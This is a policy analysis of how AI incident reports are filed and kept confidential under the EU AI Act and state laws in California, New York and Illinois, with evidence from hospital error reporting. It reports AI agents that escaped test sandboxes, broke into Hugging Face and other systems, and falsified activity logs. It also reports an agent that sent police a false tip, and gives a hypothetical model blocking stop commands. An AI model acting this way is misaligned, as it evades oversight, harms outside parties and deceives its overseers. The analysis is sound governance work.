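New York's first summary is due on 1 January 2028, a year after its law takes effect. It must leave out the same information as California's but will cover more. The office can add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. The summary goes to the governor and eight legislators: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of two technology committees. The records exemption does not cover the summary, so anyone else should be able to request a copy.

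Illinois requires the same contents as New York but gives its agency until 1 January 2029, by which time developers will have been filing reports there for two years.

### How reports travel inside the EU

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) puts its start at 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have applied. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems. Until then, only providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report incidents under the Act.

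Article 55 does not require the AI Office to forward these providers' reports to all 27 member states, so a government might not learn of an incident unless the provider or the AI Office chose to tell it.

From December 2027, reports on high-risk systems will instead go first to a national market surveillance authority. If the country where the incident happened is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance directs the report to the authority in the country where the business using the system is located, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. The authority must then notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted itself, according to the full text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). If the incident breached fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as a data protection regulator or an equality commission.

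The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim of incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. A single report of a faulty hiring tool in Portugal may look like a local problem, but similar reports from Finland and Greece would suggest a problem with the tool itself. The Commission would be the first to have all three reports.

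### What Article 78 protects

Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality clause, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It protects information including trade secrets, other confidential business information, intellectual property and source code, according to *Article 78 Confidentiality*. It also protects investigations and national security.

The American exemptions remove the public's right to demand a report, while Article 78 limits what officials who hold one may disclose. It limits them only as far as necessary to protect these interests, so a fact that threatens none of them is not secret merely because it appears in a report. This may be why the Commission felt able to confirm that it had OpenAI's report on the German wiki incident. The Commission did not say when the report arrived, though it is hard to see which protected interest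 would have suffered if it had.

Two paragraphs of Article 78 permit disclosure. Under Article 78(4), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, confidentiality does not affect the authorities' rights and duties regarding the exchange of information and "the dissemination of warnings". A regulator therefore can't cite Article 78 to withhold a warning it has a duty to issue.

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. They can do so only if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to learn what the AI Office knows. For this to work, governments would have to negotiate the agreement before an incident occurs.

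### Asking the Commission for a report

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access, gives citizens and residents a right to request documents from the Commission, including those sent by companies. The AI Act contains no blanket exemption from it like those in the American states.

The Commission must refuse a request for an incident report if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It would normally consult the company before deciding. The EU's courts have let the Commission presume that certain kinds of investigation file are confidential as a whole, and it might seek the same treatment for incident reports.

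The applicant's position is nevertheless better than in California. The Commission must explain a refusal and consider releasing the harmless parts. The applicant can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to court or to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Someone who requested OpenAI's wiki report could point out that journalists and researchers had already published much of the story, which weakens any claim that those parts are commercially sensitive. The process could take months or years, so it can help people check afterwards what the Commission knew, but it would be useless during an emergency.

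Reports to national authorities will fall under each country's own access law, and the chances of success will probably vary between countries.

### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose an AI model controls robots in two warehouses, one in Ohio and one in Belgium. In late February 2027, the robots ignore commands to stop, and a worker in each warehouse has a hand crushed. The companies that run the warehouses cut the power and assume the stop buttons were faulty.

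On 1 March the model's developer, a large American company, discovers from its logs that the model had blocked the commands. It determines the same day that it had lost control of a frontier model and that people were injured as a result, which makes this a critical safety incident. It switches off the model's access to robots everywhere, so nobody is in imminent danger. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It finishes dealing with the incident on 31 March and files each report on the last permitted day.

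| Date | What happens | Who now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer discovers the incident and determines what it is | The developer |
| 4 March | Reports reach New York and Illinois | New York's office; Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| 16 March | Reports reach California and the AI Office | Cal OES; the AI Office |
| 30 May | The developer sends its final report to the AI Office | The AI Office learns the root cause |
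| 1 January 2028 | California and New York issue summaries | Legislators and governors, and probably the public, without names |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois issues its first summary | The same groups in Illinois |

California may not learn of the incident until 12 days after New York and Illinois do. After 16 March, all three states have a short statement of what happened. The AI Office gets a fuller account and should also know the root cause by the end of May. An American official who wanted to know the root cause would have to ask the developer or hope that it had voluntarily amended its first report.

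The federal government receives nothing automatically. Ohio, where one of the injuries happened, doesn't either, because it has no AI incident law. The Belgian authorities hear from the developer only "where appropriate". Workplace-safety regulators in both places may have a record of the injuries, but it would come from employers who blame the stop buttons. Other developers, whose models might also block a command to stop, don't know about the incident.

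California's next summary is due 306 days after the discovery. The previous one was due on 1 January 2027, two months before the discovery. The new summary might record one loss of control that injured people, but it could not identify the developer. A manager of the Ohio warehouse could read it without realising that it described the accident there. If Cal OES had not reviewed the report by then, the incident would not appear until the following year's summary. The Illinois summary would come 672 days after the discovery.

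### What developers may publish

The developer in this example could have announced everything on 1 March, because the confidentiality rules apply to the copies that officials hold and not to what a company says about its own product. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI publicly described how its agents had broken into another company's systems, although Arnold and Llerena doubt that any state law required it to report the event.

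All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a frontier model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that announced a "minor software fault" after losing control of its model could face a penalty. The prohibition covers statements, so a company that says nothing is probably safer under this rule than one that publishes a half-truth.

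### Whether authorities may warn the public

European authorities clearly can warn the public. Article 78(4) preserves their power to issue warnings, and the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets national authorities alert people to dangerous products or make the company do so. The same regulation requires them to publish information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrecy. These rules leave much to the regulator's judgment.

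None of the three American laws authorises or forbids a public warning. A developer's lawyer could argue that SB 53 rules one out, because it lists who may receive a report and the public isn't on the list. Cal OES could answer that a warning is not a copy of the report. For example, it could tell warehouses to keep people away from a certain kind of robot without naming the developer or describing the model. Warning people is also a normal part of its work, which includes California's earthquake alerts. Cal OES seems to have the stronger argument, but an official would have to be confident of it when delay was dangerous and the company might be threatening to sue.

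Arnold and Llerena want governments to have explicit power to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. They point out that a software flaw may affect many firms at once, and that outside experts quickly raised useful questions about OpenAI's incident because they could discuss it openly.

California may soon revise its rules. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such an order would be hard to keep confidential if the model had many customers, since they would notice that it had stopped working.

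### Whether anyone must tell the victims

None of the five reporting duties requires the developer or an authority to notify the people harmed by an incident. In the example, the two injured workers could believe for years that a button had failed.

Other laws sometimes fill this gap. If an AI agent stole customers' personal data, data-breach laws would often require the company that held the data to notify those customers. The New York and Illinois AI laws expressly leave such duties in place. But whether these other laws apply depends on the kind of harm, and no general rule gives a person the right to know that an AI system caused it.

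That makes it harder to seek compensation. New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue over a breach of the reporting rules, so the workers could not claim damages for the developer's failure to file a report. They could still sue over the injury itself. A court could then order the developer to hand over its logs, since the exemptions apply to requests for government records and not to evidence in a lawsuit. But the workers would first need some reason to suspect the developer, and they might sue the maker of the stop buttons instead.

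## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI notified the European Commission, but it filed no formal report on at least one other incident that became known later. Over the next few months, the public learned of similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

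### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

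Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It had counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not say in its notice whose agent it was.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The statement called the incident unprecedented but left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later, and that executives at other AI companies pressed for more information. By 29 July, according to Fortune, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement.

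OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. Its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

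Two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation the same day. OpenAI had given them access but limited what they could study. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not cover the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report barely covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

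Even with these gaps, the public learned far more than an SB 53 report would have had to include. OpenAI's first public statement already covered most of the four items the law requires.

### Whether California law required a report

On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. KQED had reached the same conclusion in July because it read SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

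KQED's reading leaves out the category for models that deceive their developer, which requires no harm. That category's exclusion applies only to tests designed to bring out such deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills and that nobody planned for the models to attack a real company, so they think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

They nevertheless doubt that the law required a report, because the other conditions may not have been met. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents might only have used every available means to complete their task, which is not clearly deception. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed even harder to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

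Cal OES said no, while Arnold and Llerena thought the answer was unclear but probably no. Evidence since then has weakened Cal OES's position. METR and Redwood's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying logs is a good example of using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. Those statements could support an argument that the attack demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

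Snow testified 16 days before any of this was published. But Cal OES still defended its position in Mission Local's article, which appeared after the August reports, saying the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is true, but the question was whether it covered this one. The law's catastrophic-risk condition is vague enough that Cal OES might still win the argument in court.

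Arnold and Llerena complain that, under the law, a company has to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, and that finding out can take a long investigation. The falsified logs also illustrate this problem. Outsiders learned about them only because OpenAI chose to give researchers access.

Legislators were unhappy with the result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, so he was not a neutral source.

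### What OpenAI told the European Commission

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident before telling the public, and that Anthropic had done the same with an incident of its own (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission can't have known much more than a day before everyone else. OpenAI's report was therefore well within the five days that the Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

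At that point the AI Office could not have punished either company. The duty to report had existed for almost a year, but the office gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

In May, the maintainers of RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software, noticed what looked like malicious activity. They closed the site to new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). On 11 September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was looking into it. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but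 said they had used it for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly and reporting only its worst cases.

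That would fit OpenAI's description of the RubyGems activity as harmless. The company could also say that it hadn't finished investigating, but it had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September. If RubyGems was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline passed on 17 September at the latest; otherwise OpenAI had no deadline. The AI Office would have to decide whether it was such a breach, and it could not have done so in May because neither it nor the public knew that OpenAI was involved.

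Euractiv also states that OpenAI did not report the German wiki incident, but according to Nolan, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had an incident report from OpenAI. The Commission may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. If so, it had no account of the wiki incident from OpenAI and probably learned about it from the press.

### The AI Office's requests for information

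The Commission's first formal step was to send written questions to AI companies. In late August, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it was already talking to them closely, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

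On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests on 14 October without naming either company. On 9 October, she had told the AI Act's panel of scientific advisers that one of the topics was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

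Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He argues that an agent that escapes from a test has not been put into service in any ordinary sense, and that the people who wrote the Act never imagined this problem.

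A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, though they warn that the Act may not cover future ones.

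Scannell's reading follows the exemption's wording more closely, but it would have an odd result. OpenAI says that most of the attack came from an internal research model it never intended to release. If the exemption covers such models even after they break into someone else's servers, a developer wouldn't have to report to the AI Office on its most dangerous systems as long as it didn't sell them.

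OpenAI named two models, and the exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's first statement described only the other model as "pre-release", and Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have to argue that a released model becomes exempt again whenever OpenAI tests it.

### How the other incidents became public

The table lists nine incidents from 2026, in roughly the order in which they began.

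| Incident | When it happened | Who first made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents misuse RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | 11 September |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems | May | Google, after a newspaper asked | September |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki to trade tips | From May | Reuters | September |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications on a live US government site | May and August | Anthropic | October |
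| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health-statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister | September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic | October |
| Anthropic's models enter three companies' systems | By July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Meta's model enters another company's systems | By August | Meta | August |

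Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI, and Meta followed about a week later. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had hired the same startup, Irregular, to run the tests, and that Irregular traced the Meta incident to the problem Anthropic had just disclosed. Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed those hacks only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them, though it could have done so when Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs.

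In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to tell the government. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

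OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used the websites of two US agencies in unexpected ways, and said it had found no sign of a compromise. The same day, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Outside researchers can therefore report more serious conduct than a developer's own announcement does.

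As far as is known, no reporter prompted Anthropic's October disclosures. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which officials processed, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

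Most of that delay passed before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. The legal deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly could take months to find an incident and still report it on time.

The table includes only incidents that someone made public, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED pointed out that other developers might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. It soon emerged that Meta and Google had also had containment failures.

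### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about how well it controlled them. The claims are based on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is asking for a court order, repayment of losses and a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

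According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. Some cases might be as serious as the Hugging Face incident, while others might involve an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to see. Since SB 53 covers loss of control only when someone is hurt or killed, OpenAI could have had 80 such episodes without having to report any of them to Cal OES as losses of control.

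The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta's office says that in response to its subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) gives this alleged obstruction as much weight as the hacking. If the allegation is accurate, a state with the power to demand documents learned little about individual incidents beyond what was already public.

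These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet. At least one seems to conflict with what OpenAI has published. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August summary instead attributes the discovery to the company's own monitoring alert on 19 July, and says that OpenAI notified Hugging Face.

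Smalley quotes OpenAI's response, a statement to CNBC in which the company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its new framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support its point about other developers. But in the quoted statement, OpenAI does not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why the answers to the subpoenas contained so little information.

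A group of 15 states is demanding information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

### New reporting proposals in California and Washington

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but Mission Local reported that after the Hugging Face attack they publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened. In September the company adopted an internal framework meant to speed up its incident reporting. Neither step commits the company to much, because legislators still have to write a stronger law and the framework is voluntary.

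Governor Newsom's office initially defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. Newsom then issued an executive order that convened outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The state published a report containing their advice on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. Besides the wider incident reporting and emergency shutdowns already mentioned, the governor's office lists state-set safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development among the proposals. The state would also gain the power to limit how AI is used to design its successors.

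The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. SB 53 required reports on few, if any, of them. The recommendations alone don't change that, because only legislation can amend the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the work will fall to the next governor.

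The White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Soon after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

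In mid-October the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology jointly issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer's summary, the guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromises the rules or safeguards its operator put in place. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is not a control incident, because the agent did not cross the boundary on its own.

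This definition avoids the problem that kept the Hugging Face attack out of SB 53, because it doesn't require injury, deception or a judgment about whether 50 people might die. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, the visa applications probably would, and many of the 80 episodes in California's complaint might. The guidance also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot alter, find the root cause and fix the controls before restarting the system.

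Companies that follow the guidance would share this information with the three agencies. The federal government would then know much more than California does about what goes wrong inside AI companies. The public would see only what the agencies and developers decide to release.

### What came from publicity and what came from confidential reports

California's response depended almost entirely on public disclosure. Cal OES believed SB 53 did not require a report of the attack, so legislators could not rely on the statutory system to tell them about it. They held their hearing 20 days after OpenAI's announcement. Bonta opened an investigation, and members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking for records, though Mission Local says they got little. Newsom's order and the November recommendations came after more incidents had become public. The published incidents gave officials something specific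 to respond to, though other pressures may also have contributed, including a letter from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies calling for slower development.

Confidential reporting mattered more in Europe. OpenAI's notice gave the AI Office a short head start and direct contact with the company, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered gave it a basis for asking harder questions. It is unclear how much this changed, because newspapers reported the same incidents almost immediately and the Commission also questioned many companies that had disclosed no incident. The AI Office might have sent much the same letters based on news reports alone.

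This comparison is somewhat unfair to confidential reports, because outsiders can't see a private warning the way they can see a hearing. The AI Office could, for example, have persuaded OpenAI to halt a risky test in late July without the public knowing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, but nobody outside those conversations knows what came of them. The federal demand for immediate disclosure is also hard to credit to public disclosure alone, because Anthropic both announced the visa applications and reported them directly to the government.

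The figure of 80 losses of control came out through both publicity and the legal power to demand answers. Publicity about Hugging Face led Bonta to investigate, the investigation led OpenAI to give officials the number in private, and the lawsuit made it public. Bonta might never have asked without the publicity, and might have had only the blog posts if the state could not legally demand answers. Other developers will have noticed that information OpenAI gave a state office ended up in a public complaint.

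OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not prove that developers can be relied on to publish. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and was examining the evidence, so OpenAI risked someone else identifying its agents first. At RubyGems, the maintainers had seen only what looked like malicious activity, and it took outside researchers four months to trace it to OpenAI.

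## Does confidentiality make people report more?

A promise of confidentiality probably makes individuals report more if they fear punishment and believe the promise. There is much less evidence that confidentiality changes what companies report when the law already requires reports, as AI laws do. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and aviation. Hospital staff leave much harm unreported even when their reports stay inside the hospital, often because they do not recognise it as harm.

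### Why people keep quiet about mistakes

Someone who reports a mistake may face a lawsuit, punishment by an employer or regulator, or bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who avoid repeating the mistake. A promise of confidentiality should therefore lead to more reports, as long as it covers whatever the reporter is afraid of.

The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other side and from outsiders, a process called *discovery*. According to *To Err Is Human* (2000), a study by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judges usually allow such a demand if it might lead to usable evidence. A hospital's report on a failed operation could therefore help the patient's lawyer identify a witness or a cause, even if the jury never sees the report. Reports about other patients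 can help too. In one case, a patient injured by a pacemaker implant won access to records of other implants, to support a claim that the hospital had supervised its doctors badly.

Removing names from a report gives only partial protection, since a lawyer who works out who wrote it can make that person testify. In the 1990s the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, went further by copying the facts it needed from hospitals' analyses of serious failures into a database, then destroying the analyses. The Institute of Medicine wanted Congress to add a legal *privilege*, a rule that keeps a document out of court.

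The public-records exemptions in the three states' AI laws are weaker than a privilege, because a plaintiff can still ask a court for the developer's own records. The exemptions mainly protect developers from bad publicity and from lawsuits by people who would learn of the incident only if the report were public.

### One system for serious harm and another for near misses

*To Err Is Human* concluded in 1999 that preventable medical errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality*. Some members of the committee that wrote *To Err Is Human* wanted to protect all information about errors from disclosure, while others thought the public had a right to it.

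The Institute of Medicine proposed two systems. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to their state, which would investigate and publish its findings, and patients could use the reports in court. Near misses and minor harm would go to voluntary systems that kept the reports confidential and privileged. The Institute noted that serious injuries are "easy to identify and hard to conceal". If so, confidentiality would do little to increase reporting of the most serious events and much more to increase reporting of near misses, which a hospital can easily keep to itself.

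The American AI laws do almost the opposite. Three of their four categories require harm, and the reports stay secret, although the committee thought requests for confidentiality "seem inappropriate" for such events. The laws also give developers no privileged channel for reporting near misses. An AI incident report might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, which is rarely true of a report on a surgical error. That risk is a reason to withhold technical details, but not to hide the whole event.

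In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend a division like the committee's for AI incidents, with reporting mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser harm.

### Twenty years of legal protection in American hospitals

Congress enacted the confidential half of the proposal in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can send information about errors to a *patient safety organisation*, an outside body that analyses the reports and advises its members. Information the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends becomes privileged, with limited exceptions. The patient's medical record isn't privileged, so an injured patient can still use it in court. A national database is supposed to pool what these organisations learn.

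*The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that more than half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation in 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But the national database has largely failed. Of the 44 organisations that said they worked with hospitals, only three sent it any data in 2022. It received about 200,000 reports that year, while a single organisation told the inspectors that it collects 500,000 a year.

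Mistrust is part of the reason. State courts have disagreed about what the Act protects, and some hospitals suspect that the health department would use the database to punish them. The database also accepts only one data format, which about half of the organisations use, and gives them little useful analysis in return. HHS OIG interviewed only five organisations and four hospitals, so its study can suggest why participation is low but not how much each reason matters.

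A patient-safety group also told HHS OIG that hospitals may be abusing the privilege by reporting an event mainly to keep the patient's family from finding out about it. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens.

Supporters of confidentiality can fairly say that the Act did not give hospitals the certainty they needed. But some hospitals still don't trust this federal protection after 20 years, and an AI company has even less reason to rely on a new state exemption that no court has interpreted.

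### How much harm do hospitals record?

A count of reports doesn't show how many events went unreported. Estimating that number requires finding events independently, as the health department's inspectors did twice.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors examined the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events, and 189 hospitals answered for 293 of them.

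The hospitals had captured 40 of the 293 events, or 14 percent, including only two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 14 percent, because the inspectors asked about two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost the reports or been unwilling to hand them over.

All of these were internal reports that the public could not see, and state laws often shielded such records from lawsuits. Secrecy from outsiders was therefore not enough to make staff report. But nurses could still have reason for fear, because their own managers could read the reports.

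The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. They found 299 harm events and received answers from hospitals about 266 of them. The hospitals had missed 49 percent and definitely captured 35 percent. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the hospitals had captured the other 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

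Most of the apparent improvement in reporting may come from hospitals looking harder for events, rather than from staff becoming more willing to report them. The later study also counted events that hospitals had found by means other than staff reports. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent.

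Hospitals also often didn't tell the authorities about events they had captured internally, even when rules required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) looked at the 94 events that hospitals had definitely captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. State rules covered eight of the 15, and hospitals reported only one of those to a state. Two of the seven they didn't report to a state had contributed to a patient's death.

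These numbers are too small to give a reliable national rate, but an earlier study had a similar result. In the 2008 sample, state rules covered 35 events and hospitals reported three events to states. The later sample had only eight events, too few for the inspectors to test whether hospitals report more to states that keep their names secret than to states that publish them.

### What else stops people from reporting

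In the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave reasons for each event that staff had not reported. They thought staff had seen nothing to report in 62 percent of all events, for example because the harm was a known side effect or nobody had made an obvious mistake. Another 25 percent were events of a kind that staff usually reported. The administrators suspected that staff had been too busy to report these or had expected a colleague to do it.

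This suggests that confidentiality can persuade people who are hesitating to report, but not people who see nothing to report. HHS OIG calculated that hospitals would have captured only 38 percent of events even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report.

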